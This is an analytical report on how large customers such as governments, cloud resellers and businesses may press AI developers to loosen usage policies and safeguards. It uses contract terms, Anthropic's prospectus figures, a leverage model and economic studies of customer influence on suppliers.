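# How large customers influence AI developers' safety and usage policies

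## The rules AI developers set and the customers who buy from them

AI developers such as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, publish rules on how people may use their models and statements of how they will keep them safe. They also sell access to these models to businesses, cloud companies and governments. Sometimes a customer asks for a use that the developer forbids. For example, a national police force might want a model to follow the organisers of street protests across social media, when the developer's rules ban tracking people without their consent. Does the police force or the developer give way, and does the developer give way more readily to a large customer?

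Customers' influence on a developer's rules matters most where the law is thin, because those rules may be the only limit on a use. In *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, Brianna Rosen finds such gaps in the law on AI-enabled domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and describes usage policies as an attempt by private companies to fill them. Rosen thinks the attempt is inadequate because a contract cannot replace a public framework. This is a reason to make better law, but until that law exists, the outcome still depends on what the developer and its customer agree to.

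### Where a rule can sit

A developer's most visible rules are in its usage policy, which sets out what customers may and may not do with its models. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans using Claude to design weapons, to track a person's movements or online activities without consent, or to suggest whom the police should investigate. It allows some other uses only under certain conditions. For example, a lender that uses Claude to recommend approving or refusing a loan must have a qualified person review the recommendation and must tell the applicant that AI helped produce it. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, contain many similar bans and require customers to get OpenAI's review and approval before any national security, intelligence or law enforcement use.

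Anthropic and OpenAI both openly reserve the right to grant exceptions, which are contract terms that let a named customer do something the usage policy forbids to others. Anthropic may tailor its restrictions for certain government customers if it judges the remaining restrictions and safeguards adequate. OpenAI may make case-by-case exceptions for specific partners, each limited to the approved partner, use and conditions. OpenAI also publishes minimum requirements for national security and law enforcement work. Every such customer must keep human judgment over high-stakes decisions, including the use of force, and must respect OpenAI's prohibitions on mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic's clause on tailored contracts sets no equivalent minimum.

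The resulting contracts can differ substantially from developers' published policies. Anthropic had a separate usage policy for the Pentagon's work, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. By January 2026, that policy permitted foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

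Developers enforce their rules with technical safeguards, such as training a model to refuse certain requests or filtering its inputs and outputs. These safeguards can also vary by customer. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* describes models that "refuse less" when they handle classified material, and says they went through the same safety testing as the company's other models. Anthropic also runs programmes through which vetted users can apply for adjusted safeguards for some work in cybersecurity and the life sciences. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models on its own cloud, lets every customer adjust the sensitivity of its content filters but requires approval to turn them partly or fully off. Only customers with a Microsoft account team or in an eligible programme can apply, which probably favours large accounts.

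Unlike the other safeguards, monitoring depends on stored records. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that the most sophisticated misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts, so a system that checks each exchange and then discards it will miss the pattern. Many businesses, however, want zero data retention, under which the developer stores neither their prompts nor the model's answers. Anthropic grants this organisation by organisation, with exceptions for legal duties and for combating misuse, but still keeps the results of its automated safety classifiers.

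Under Anthropic's newer arrangement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, customers can keep the records in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's automated systems scan the records, and warnings go to the customer's staff with no need for an Anthropic employee to look. Nicole Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that OpenAI announced a comparable system in August. This design is sensible for a bank worried about stolen passwords, but it offers less protection when the customer itself breaks the rules, because the warning goes to that same customer.

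A safety framework is a developer's published statement of the tests and protections it requires before training or releasing a powerful model. It governs the developer's own conduct, but it can also affect what customers are able to buy. In 2024, Anthropic announced in *Expanding access to Claude for government* that it had made exceptions to let selected agencies use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis. The exceptions applied only to models at AI Safety Level 2, a tier in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under a condition like that, an agency that wants the newest model has an interest in how the developer classifies it.

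The invented police force could get its way at any of these places while the developer leaves every word of its usage policy unchanged.

| Where the rule sits | How the police force gets its way | What an outsider could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | The developer accepts the force's description of the work as anonymised trend analysis, which its policy allows | Nothing, unless someone sees the actual work |
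| Contract | The developer signs an exception for lawful public-order monitoring | Nothing, unless one side discloses the contract |
| Safeguards | The developer supplies a version of the model that refuses less, or switches off a filter for this one account | Perhaps the announcement of a special government model |
| Monitoring and retention | The developer agrees to keep no records, and the force ignores a ban that formally still applies | Nothing, and the developer may not notice either |
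| Safety framework | The developer places its newest model in a lower risk tier, so that an existing exception covers it | The published tier, though not the reason for it |

Anyone who judges developers only by comparing successive versions of their usage policies will miss concessions of this kind.

### Who buys, and through which channel

How much a developer can learn about a customer's conduct depends heavily on the route by which the model reaches that customer.

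A business that buys directly from an AI developer signs a contract with that developer. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* makes the usage policy part of the contract and applies it to the customer's own users too. Anthropic runs the service for these customers, so its staff and systems can monitor the traffic, subject to the retention terms each customer has obtained. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists three special arrangements: an older form of zero data retention, a set-up for customers under the US health-privacy law HIPAA, and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards.

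Many buyers are firms that build a product on top of a model, such as a legal research tool or a coding assistant. The firm signs the developer's terms and then writes its own contract with the people who use the product. The developer sees requests from the firm's account and may know little about who is behind them. Microsoft is in this position when it offers Claude in its office software. Organisations once had to opt in to Anthropic's separate commercial terms before their staff could use Claude there. In December 2025 Microsoft began replacing that step with a switch in its own settings. Under the new arrangement, Anthropic is a subprocessor, a company that handles data on Microsoft's behalf.

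Cloud companies resell models alongside computing power and storage. The customer usually pays the cloud company and accepts its terms, and often only the cloud company can see how the customer uses the model. Microsoft says that when it sells OpenAI's models, OpenAI has no access to the prompts and answers. Microsoft employees may review material that the company's systems have flagged. For approved customers, Microsoft neither stores this material nor has employees review it, though automated checks may continue.

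Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers models from several developers through its Bedrock service. According to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, those developers cannot enter the accounts in which their models run. Under AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, two of Anthropic's high-end models, for up to 30 days, and its staff may review what the classifiers flag. AWS shares none of the retained data with the developers, and it exempts customers eligible for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards from retention until the end of 2026. Who holds the records can change within a year, since an earlier 2026 version of Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* gave Anthropic itself the right to retain and review such data for designated models, even when the customer came through a cloud company.

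A developer can remain involved when customers buy its models through a cloud company. When a customer buys Claude through Microsoft's Foundry service, Anthropic operates the model and processes the data. A developer may also keep legal rights over a customer with whom it has no direct contract. Microsoft names xAI and Meta as third-party beneficiaries, entitled to enforce their own terms against customers who use their models on Foundry. But a developer can make little use of that right if it cannot find out about breaches. OpenAI exercises control earlier, by requiring its approval before any company acts as an intermediary giving others direct access to its models.

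Contractors deploy models on systems that developers cannot access. Anthropic announced in 2025 that Palantir, a US data-analysis company with large defence contracts, had integrated Claude into work on classified networks. Rosen identifies Palantir as the main route by which Claude reaches the British Ministry of Defence. In the American case, the companies that operated the platforms agreed to the Pentagon version of Anthropic's usage policy. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called that policy "a purely contractual limit", because Anthropic could not enforce it by technical means or directly see how the Pentagon used the model. The government version of Claude records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the system that produces them cannot block anything.

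Anthropic also told a federal appeals court that it had no "kill switch" for a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). The company had a motive to emphasize how little control it had, since the government was accusing it of being able to interfere with military systems. But the district court treated Anthropic's lack of access as undisputed.

Governments also buy for themselves. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Other US agencies can buy Anthropic's products through Carahsoft, a company that resells software to government. These agencies still accept a government version of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, so the usage policy remains an agreement between the agency and Anthropic. Under that version, a revision to the usage policy generally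 doesn't apply until the agency's current order ends, unless the agency buys more in the meantime or a change in the law requires it. If the agency considers a revision material, it and Anthropic must negotiate.

### The claim that large customers loosen the rules

The worry that large customers weaken developers' rules rests on four premises:

1. A few large customers supply much of a developer's revenue.
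2. This concentration gives them leverage, the ability to change a seller's decision by making refusal cost the seller more than agreement.
3. Large customers want looser rules than the developer has set.
4. Developers then loosen the rules, in the published policy or somewhere less visible.

The argument depends on all of these premises, and any one could be false even if the others are true. A customer that supplies a large share of revenue may have little leverage if it cannot find a comparable model elsewhere. Large customers also may not want looser rules. For example, a bank that insists on keeping its records under its own encryption keys wants confidentiality and may have no wish to do anything the usage policy forbids, even if the developer loses some ability to detect misuse.

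The fourth premise is the hardest to establish, because developers relax rules for reasons unconnected with any one buyer. They may find that a ban blocks harmless work, follow a competitor, or approve of the use in question. Anthropic gave the last of these reasons for its 2024 exceptions, arguing that foreign intelligence analysis could help to combat human trafficking and warn of military activity in time for diplomacy. A company would probably offer such a justification whether or not a valuable contract had prompted the change, so the stated reason is weak evidence. Timing is weak evidence too, because a rule loosened shortly after a large sale may have been due for revision anyway. Better evidence would show that the customer asked for the change, and that the developer would have lost business it could not easily replace if it had refused.

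## What gives a customer leverage

A customer's share of revenue is a poor guide to what a developer would lose by refusing its request. The chips that run a model for one buyer can usually run it for another, so a developer with a waiting list may quickly replace a very large customer. A small customer, meanwhile, may be able to cause losses far larger than its own bill. Measuring leverage therefore requires estimating the whole loss that would follow a refusal and comparing it with what the developer would lose by agreeing.

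### The cost of refusing and the cost of agreeing

Call the developer's expected loss from refusing L, and its cost of conceding C. The developer has reason to concede when L is greater than C. The expected loss has four components:

L = p × (M − R + H)

- M is the margin the customer brings in each year, meaning its payments minus the costs that stop if it leaves.
- R is the margin that the freed capacity earns from other buyers.
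- H is any further harm the customer can inflict, such as taking other customers with it.
- p is the chance that the customer carries out its threat.

C is harder to quantify. Employees may resign over a concession, and other customers may trust the developer less or ask for the same exception. The newly permitted use may also expose the developer to lawsuits. If the company's leaders care about its stated mission, they will also count damage to that mission. That damage has no market price, so two developers facing the same L may decide differently. Some developers deliberately raise C by making promises that would damage them if broken.

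C also depends on where the developer makes the concession. A confidential exception puts less of the developer's reputation at risk than a change to the published usage policy, so a developer under pressure has a reason to prefer the exception. If C is zero or negative, the developer loses nothing by making the change and would make it for any customer, so leverage doesn't explain the change.

### How a 2% customer can outweigh a 12% customer

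A hypothetical developer has revenue of $10 billion a year and keeps half of every dollar after the costs of serving the customer. Other buyers would immediately take over capacity that now brings in up to $1.2 billion, paying 5% less for it.

Suppose a retail chain provides 12% of an AI developer's revenue and a government ministry provides 2%, and each asks for an exception that would cost the developer $80 million. The retail chain can withdraw only its own business, but the ministry can also tell its contractors, who provide another 20% of the revenue, to stop using the developer's models.

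| Yearly amounts in $ million | Retail chain (12% of revenue) | Ministry (2% of revenue) |
|---|---|---|
| Lost margin, M | 600 | 100 |
| Margin from reselling the customer's own capacity, R | 540 | 90 |
| Further harm, H | 0 | 550 |
| Loss if the customer carries out its threat | 60 | 560 |
| Chance that it does so, p | 50% | 25% |
| Expected loss from refusing, L | 30 | 140 |
| Cost of conceding, C | 80 | 80 |
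| Reason to concede? | No | Yes |

The ministry's H comes from the contractors. If they left, the developer would lose $1 billion of margin and recover $450 million of it from buyers on the waiting list, for a net loss of $550 million. The developer therefore has reason to give way to the ministry as long as the chance of retaliation is above one in seven. It should refuse the retail chain even if the chain is certain to leave, because it would lose only $60 million.

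The result depends heavily on the waiting list. If the developer needed three months to find new buyers, L for the retail chain would rise to about $98 million, enough to justify conceding. With no waiting buyers, L would be $300 million for the retail chain and $275 million for the ministry, so the larger customer would have more leverage. Revenue concentration therefore matters most when demand is weak or when the developer has built something that only one customer can use.

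### Outside options and switching costs

How likely a customer is to carry out a threat to leave depends on its outside option, which is what it would have if the deal failed. The developer's outside option is the margin it could earn from other buyers. Neither side has reason to accept terms worse than its outside option, so the side with better alternatives can demand better terms.

Switching costs weaken a customer's threat to leave. Suppose the exception is worth $40 million a year to the retail chain, but moving to another developer would cost $100 million in rewritten software, new security checks and retraining. If the two models are equally good, the move pays for itself only after two and a half years. A developer that knows this can doubt that the chain would leave over the exception alone. Large customers have often built more software around a model than small ones, so the size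 that makes them valuable to a developer can also make them slow to leave. Some customers may still carry out a threat at a loss, to show their other suppliers that their threats are serious. A government that buys from thousands of companies has more reason to do this than a retailer.

Switching costs also affect how much a developer has to lose. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) presents a theoretical model of developers and the firms that build on their models. If those firms could switch freely, developers would undercut one another until none earned anything from serving them. Switching costs, such as investment in infrastructure that suits only one model, prevent this. They therefore reduce a customer's leverage by making the customer less likely to leave, but also increase it by letting the developer earn a margin that it would lose if the customer left.

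The evidence on how easily AI customers can switch is mixed. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) studied data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to many developers' models. Apps there commonly used several models at once, and a customer that does this can move some of its work from one model to another without dropping either. The paper also found signs that the models differed enough for developers to keep some power over prices. OpenRouter probably attracts the customers who find switching easiest. An agency that has approved only one model for a classified network would find it much harder.

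Switching developers can become harder even while prices fall. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of the economics of AI agents, gives two reasons. Developers use different formats for connecting a model to outside software, so a customer that moves must rewrite those connections. Developers also make the service cheaper by storing material that a customer's agents use repeatedly, and the customer loses that benefit when it leaves.

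Open-weight models, whose developers publish the files needed to run them, give customers a better alternative to their current developer. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* argues that these models limit what other developers can charge even if no customer switches, because the threat of switching is credible. The survey's main example is DeepSeek-V3, which performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o at roughly a twentieth of the price. The threat of switching probably gives customers leverage over usage policies too. A customer that runs an open-weight model on its own machines has no outside company monitoring its requests, which may appeal to a customer whose intended use is forbidden. The threat is weaker when the work requires a model better than any open-weight one.

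### Hold-up

A customer's leverage can grow after both sides sign a contract. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) explains why with the example of a printing press. The owner installs the press for a publisher who agrees to pay $5,500 a day. The press costs $1,500 a day to run, and its purchase price works out to another $4,000 a day over its life, so the owner just breaks even.

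Once the press is in place, the owner's best alternative is the second publisher's offer of $3,500 a day. If the first publisher now refuses to pay more than, say, $4,000, the owner does better to accept than to turn to the second publisher. The first publisher can extract at most just under $2,000 a day this way. The $2,000 is M − R in the test above, because the owner earns $4,000 a day over running costs from the first publisher and would earn $2,000 from the second. Without a second publisher, the owner could only move the press elsewhere, where it would bring in $1,000 a day over running costs, and the amount at risk would rise to $3,000.

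A seller that invests in something that suits one buyer loses its alternatives, and the buyer can then demand better terms. Economists call this hold-up. Klein and colleagues build on the economist Oliver Williamson, who had described how a seller with many possible partners before a deal may have very few after it.

Other customers could readily use a general-purpose model, but adapting it to one agency's secure network is much more specialised work, and a developer that loses the agency may recover little of what it spent on that work. An agency could therefore accept the developer's usage policy at first and ask for an exception once the developer has done the work. The developer would then lose more by refusing than it would have when it signed, even if the agency's share of its revenue had not changed.

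The owner of the press could also hold up the newspaper by threatening to remove the press unless the newspaper paid more. A newspaper cannot easily miss a day while it looks for another press. Klein and colleagues note that this threat is credible even when it is illegal, because a short stoppage can cost more than giving in. They suggest that this is one reason newspapers generally own their presses, while book publishers, who can wait, generally do not. Similarly, an AI developer could tighten its usage policy after a customer has built its operations around a model. Anthropic's government terms give agencies some protection against this by generally delaying policy revisions until an agency's current order ends.

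Contracts solve only part of the problem because, as Klein and colleagues point out, the parties cannot foresee every contingency, and going to court is slow and expensive. Companies therefore also rely on each other's fear of losing future business. That fear restrains a large customer less if the developer needs the next order more than the customer needs the next model.

### Influence that does not come from leverage

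Customers sometimes change a developer's mind by giving it better information. If a hospital shows that a ban blocks harmless medical work, the developer may conclude that it would lose nothing by lifting the ban. This is persuasion rather than leverage, and it works even for a customer whose business matters little to the developer. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the developer would have made the same change if a much less important customer had made the same argument.

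Regulation differs from leverage because it binds developers whether or not they sell anything to the government. *Competing for government procurement contracts* (Flammer, 2018) separates the government's role as a customer from its role as a rule-maker for business, but the two can overlap. A law that requires the same conduct of every developer is regulation, but a ministry that uses a legal power to punish one supplier for refusing its terms is bargaining as a customer, and the punishment belongs in H.

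A customer can also have power over a developer as its supplier. For example, a cloud company uses its leverage as a customer when it threatens to stop reselling a developer's model, and its leverage as a supplier when it threatens to withhold the chips the model runs on. A single negotiation may involve both threats, which makes it hard to tell which one affected the outcome.

### Large customers and suppliers' profits

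Researchers have studied dependence on large customers in other industries for decades, and much of this work concerns money. In Fox Business' *More Customers Aren't Always Better, Survey Finds* (2012), the accounting researcher Panos Patatoukas describes the conventional view that major customers force suppliers to cut prices, extend credit and hold extra stock.

Patatoukas challenged that view in *Customer-Base Concentration* (2012), which measures concentration by squaring each major customer's share of a supplier's sales and adding the results. A supplier that makes half its sales to one customer scores 0.25, while one with five customers at 10% each scores 0.05. According to *Suppliers Benefit from Having Just a Few Big Customers* in strategy+business, Patatoukas examined 45,442 business relationships from 1977 to 2006. Suppliers with a few major customers had lower gross margins, which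 fits the idea that they gave price concessions. But they also spent less on selling and administration and held less stock, and their return on assets was 2.2% better on average.

A supplier with higher profits can still depend on a large customer. If that customer is cheap to serve, the supplier has more margin to lose when the customer leaves, so Patatoukas's finding is compatible with strong customer leverage.

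Patatoukas included only firms with positive operating margins, which leaves an important gap in the finding. *Customer-base concentration, profitability and distress across the corporate life cycle* (Irvine, Park and Yildizhan, 2013) also includes loss-making firms. It covers 49,760 yearly records of US suppliers from 1977 to 2007, about 22% of which showed operating losses. Among firms that had been public for seven years or less, the fifth with the least concentrated customers had an average return on assets of −0.7%, compared with −8.9% for the fifth with the most concentrated customers. Young firms that depended on a few customers were also more likely to fall into financial distress.

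Irvine and colleagues attribute this to hold-up and to high fixed costs, since a young firm that has invested in serving one customer cannot quickly cut its spending when orders fall. An AI developer that is still losing money may be in a similar position. If a customer's departure could threaten its survival or next funding round, that danger adds to H, and L may be much larger than the lost margin.

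Both studies would miss the ministry in the worked example. US accounting rules require companies to disclose customers that account for more than 10% of sales, and the researchers built their measure from those disclosures. Irvine and colleagues also left out government customers.

### Large customers and suppliers' conduct

Profits show whether customers can extract money, not whether they can change a developer's conduct, such as its usage policy. The classic account of how customers affect conduct is resource dependence theory. In *The External Control of Organizations*, Pfeffer and Salancik (1978) argue that organisations are not autonomous, because they must satisfy whoever controls the resources they need. They report two studies of dependence on government. In the first, Israeli managers whose firms made more of their sales to the government said they would give up more return to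 invest in an area it wanted to develop. In the second, American defence contractors that depended more on the government replied more positively to women seeking jobs.

These results bear closely on AI usage policies because the firms adjusted something other than price. But both are correlations. In the American case, the law also required contractors to offer women equal opportunities, so the effect of customer leverage is hard to separate from the effect of regulation.

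Beckman and Phillips (2005) offer a more detailed test in *Interorganizational Determinants of Promotion*. They matched 187 offices of large US law firms with 2,714 corporate clients for 1997 to 2000 to see whether clients with women in senior positions led the firms to promote more women to partner. The number of women partners grew by about 4.5% a year in an average firm whose client had no women in the three positions studied, and by 6.9% if the client's chief executive was a woman.

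Dependence on a client made this effect much stronger. Beckman and Phillips estimate that an average firm would take 15 years to double its number of women partners if its client had no women in leadership positions. If the firm had only one client, and a woman ran that client, it would take five years. The clients' leadership had no such effect on the promotion of men or racial minorities, which makes it less likely that the law firms' faster growth or generally progressive views explain the result.

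When the woman was the client's chief lawyer, the effect was about the same whether the law firm had many clients or few, which does not fit a simple account of leverage. A chief lawyer deals with the firm regularly and can recommend particular people, so persuasion and personal contact may explain more of the effect in that case. Beckman and Phillips also argue that a client may influence a firm without explicit pressure, because the firm anticipates what the client wants. This makes evidence about AI developers harder to find, since a developer might loosen a rule to keep a customer that never asked, leaving no record of a request.

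The largest study of conduct, *Socially Responsible Corporate Customers* (Dai, Liang and Ng, 2019), compared ratings for social and environmental responsibility across 34,117 pairs of customers and suppliers in 50 countries from 2003 to 2015. When a customer's rating was one standard deviation higher, its suppliers' later social and environmental performance improved by about 8% in total. Suppliers had no comparable effect on their customers, and the version published in 2021 reports the same one-way influence.

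Responsible customers may choose suppliers that are already improving. To address this, Dai and colleagues looked at shareholder votes on social responsibility proposals at the customer companies. Chance largely determines whether a close vote passes or fails, so the suppliers of companies where a proposal narrowly passed should otherwise resemble those of companies where one narrowly failed. Suppliers whose customers had narrowly passed a proposal scored about 7 points higher the following year on a 100-point scale. The result was significant only at the 10% level, so it is suggestive evidence at best.

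The study's findings on bargaining power are the most relevant to AI. Dai and colleagues found that customers had more influence when they themselves had few competitors, and less when the supplier's industry was concentrated or the supplier spent heavily on research or held many patents. The leading AI developers are few and do a great deal of research, so these results suggest that they should be harder to influence than an ordinary supplier. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the research result may have a cause other than bargaining power, since innovative suppliers may have less to learn from their customers.

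In both the law-firm study and the supply-chain study, customers raised their suppliers' standards. A hospital or bank could likewise use its leverage to obtain stricter safeguards from an AI developer, but customers can also use leverage to loosen them. Neither study examined a customer that wanted permission for something its supplier had forbidden. Employees also rarely resign in protest when a supplier promotes more women or cuts pollution, whereas they might if an AI developer relaxed its policies.

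Public buyers may reward responsible suppliers. Flammer examined 27,062 yearly records of US public companies from 1992 to 2013, using an index that counts a company's strengths in its treatment of employees, customers, the environment and society. Each additional point was associated with 8.8% more in federal contracts. To test whether responsibility caused the difference, Flammer used state laws that let directors consider people other than shareholders. These laws raised companies' scores for reasons unrelated to any particular contract, and the estimated effect was still 7.5%. If AI purchasing works the same way, a developer known for weakening its rules could lose some government business, which would add to C.

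The effect almost disappeared for Pentagon contracts, where one more point on the index went with an increase of only 1.7%, statistically indistinguishable from zero, compared with 7.1% at other agencies. Flammer's explanation is that political forces matter more in defence purchasing, and that defence contractors have little competition to stand out from. Companies that gave more to political campaigns did receive more from the Pentagon, but not clearly more from other agencies. AI developers compete more directly with one another than most traditional arms makers do, so the Pentagon result may not fully apply to them. Flammer also found that responsibility mattered most in the first few years of a company's dealings with the government and made no difference after ten years, so a developer's reputation for restraint is likely to help it more in winning a first contract than in keeping an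 old one.

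## How much revenue comes from a few customers

Most of the evidence on whether a few large customers supply much of a developer's revenue comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus the company filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public. Anthropic amended the prospectus on 2 November to add third-quarter results.

### Anthropic's largest customers

Two customers each accounted for 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, according to *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026). In the first nine months of 2026, no customer accounted for more than 10%, and the five largest together accounted for about 25%. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) also reports the 25% figure.

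These percentages apply to different totals. Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026), and $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026).

| | 2025 | January to September 2026 |
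|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $4.6 billion | $33.2 billion |
| Largest customers | Two at 12% each | Five at about 25% together, none above 10% |
| Average revenue from each of these customers | $550 million | $1.7 billion |
| Share sold through cloud companies | 47% | 48% |

Each of Anthropic's largest customers now provides a smaller share of its revenue, but could withdraw about three times as much money as before.

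Patatoukas's measure of customer concentration would give Anthropic a score of 0.029 for 2025 but zero for the first nine months of 2026, when no customer passed the 10% disclosure threshold. The measure leaves out customers below that threshold, so the score could be zero even if five customers together provided a quarter of the revenue.

Anthropic does not name the two customers of 2025, but the most likely candidates are the coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot. In August of that year, VentureBeat reported, citing unnamed sources, that the two accounted for about $1.2 billion when Anthropic's sales were running at $4 billion a year. QbitAI (2026), a Chinese technology outlet, notes in its account of the draft prospectus that both tools also offer other developers' models. Either could therefore have moved work away from Claude without rebuilding its product.

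A much broader group of businesses supplies most of Anthropic's revenue. Sacra, a firm that researches companies for investors, reports that customers paying at least $100,000 brought in $26.1 billion in the twelve months to September 2026, or 74% of the total. That percentage is consistent with news reports of the filing, which imply total revenue of about $35.3 billion for those twelve months. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports more than 11,900 such customers, about 250 of whom paid more than $10 million.

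These customers paid about $2.2 million each on average, or 0.006% of Anthropic's revenue. Even the $10 million needed to join the top 250 is only 0.03%. The 74% figure therefore shows that Anthropic depends on businesses in general, but it is little evidence of how much any one of them could affect Anthropic by leaving. Some of these small accounts belong to very large companies. Fried reports that half of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies, pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, but that those companies spent less than 0.1% of their total expenses on it in the third quarter.

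### How easily customers can leave

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its contracts let customers reduce their usage or leave with little or no notice (Herrera and Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from fees that vary with use, a figure also reported in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026). Many of its largest customers have no long-term contract, according to Reuters' account of an earlier draft of the prospectus, summarised in *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026).

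Sacra cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. Spellbook's reason was competition rather than usage policy, but a customer that wanted looser rules could switch in the same way.

Anthropic has tried to make its revenue more secure by offering discounts to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend they cannot cancel. At the end of September it had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to earn, up from $10.8 billion in June, according to Sacra. Contracted revenue grew more slowly than sales over that period and was less than the $17 billion Anthropic earned in the third quarter alone.

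Some customers have also obtained lower prices. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. This figure combines price cuts for every customer with discounts for particular customers, so it does not measure how much large customers gained by bargaining.

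A customer on a short contract can more credibly threaten to leave, but the short contract does not make its departure cost the developer more. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing capacity, which cost significantly more than capacity under its multi-year contracts. If a large customer had left, Anthropic could probably have given the freed capacity to other customers or rented less of the expensive short-term capacity.

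Weaker demand would give large customers more leverage, even if their share of revenue stayed the same, because Anthropic has promised to pay for computing for years whether or not its customers stay. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) raises the possibility that businesses will rebel against the cost of AI.

### The Ramp estimate and OpenAI's customers

A widely reported estimate suggests far greater concentration than the prospectus does. Ramp, a US company that provides businesses with payment cards and bill-paying software, estimates that 1% of customers supply 80% of business revenue at both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Get 80% of Revenue From 1% of Customers*. Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, said no other software category the company tracks is this concentrated.

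Ramp's estimate shows how unequally customers spend, but not how much leverage each one has, which depends on how many customers make up the top 1%. QbitAI reports that more than 100,000 customers run Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service alone. One per cent of 100,000 is 1,000 companies, and if they supplied 80% of revenue in equal parts, each would supply 0.08%. If a developer had only 500 customers, the top 1% would be five companies supplying 16% each.

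Ramp sees only the payments that its own clients make through it, so its data probably miss some of the customers with the most leverage, such as government ministries. Ramp may also be unable to tell that part of a company's Amazon bill was for Claude. The estimate also excludes consumers. InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* attributes about 85% of Anthropic's revenue to businesses and most of OpenAI's to consumers. If this and Ramp's estimate are both right, the top 1% of business customers supply about 68% of Anthropic's total revenue but less than 40% of OpenAI's.

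OpenAI has not disclosed what share of its revenue any single customer supplies. The best available figures are for usage, which OpenAI counts in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. PYMNTS reports that more than 9,000 organisations have each processed over 10 billion tokens through OpenAI's interface for software developers, and that nearly 200 have each passed 1 trillion. Prices differ between models, so these counts are not enough to work out how much each organisation pays.

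### Developers with other income

Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, and Microsoft from software and cloud services. xAI is part of SpaceX, which sells rocket launches and satellite internet. Losing a large AI customer would endanger Google, Meta, Microsoft or SpaceX less than it would endanger Anthropic or OpenAI.

A developer's income from other products can also give a customer more leverage. A government that buys Microsoft's office software or SpaceX's launches could withhold those orders during a dispute over an AI model. Diversification makes a developer less vulnerable to customers that buy only AI, but it may increase the influence of those that also buy its other products.

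### What cloud resale hides

The share of Anthropic's sales made through cloud companies rose from 11% in 2023 to 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025, according to QbitAI. McEachran gives 48% for the first nine months of 2026. The buyers are the cloud companies' customers, rather than the cloud companies themselves.

Anthropic can report that no customer exceeded 10% of revenue only because it counts the final buyers as customers, not the resellers. Fried names Amazon, Google and Microsoft as companies whose marketplaces sell Claude. If the three brought in 48% of revenue between them, the largest must have brought in at least 16%. A cloud company that stopped selling Claude would put more revenue at risk than any single buyer could, although some of its customers would presumably buy Claude elsewhere.

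Resale can also hide how much one final buyer spends. For example, a ministry might buy Claude through two cloud companies and also use a contractor's analysis tool built on Claude. Anthropic may see three unconnected accounts, one in the contractor's name, and never learn the ministry's total spending.

Accounting methods also affect each customer's share of revenue. When a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud company, Anthropic uses gross reporting, recording the full $100 as revenue and the cloud company's cut as a selling expense. OpenAI uses net reporting, which leaves the cut out of revenue. According to QbitAI, OpenAI has complained to investors that gross reporting inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars.

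Anthropic's customer shares are similar under gross and net reporting. In 2025 the cloud companies kept $351 million, or about 16%, of the $2.16 billion in sales they made for Anthropic. Under net reporting, Anthropic's revenue would have been about $4.2 billion, and the cloud companies' share would have been 43% instead of 47%. A customer with 12% of gross revenue would have had 13% of net revenue if it bought directly, and about 11% if it bought through a cloud company. Net figures are the better guide to leverage because they include only money the developer receives and could therefore lose.

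### The Pentagon's share

The Pentagon's two-year agreement with Anthropic had a maximum of $200 million. If the Pentagon had spent that evenly, it would have paid $100 million a year, or about 2% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue. The agreement began in July 2025, so the share for that year would have been nearer 1%. At the same rate, the Pentagon would have paid $75 million in the first nine months of 2026, or 0.2% of Anthropic's revenue for that period.

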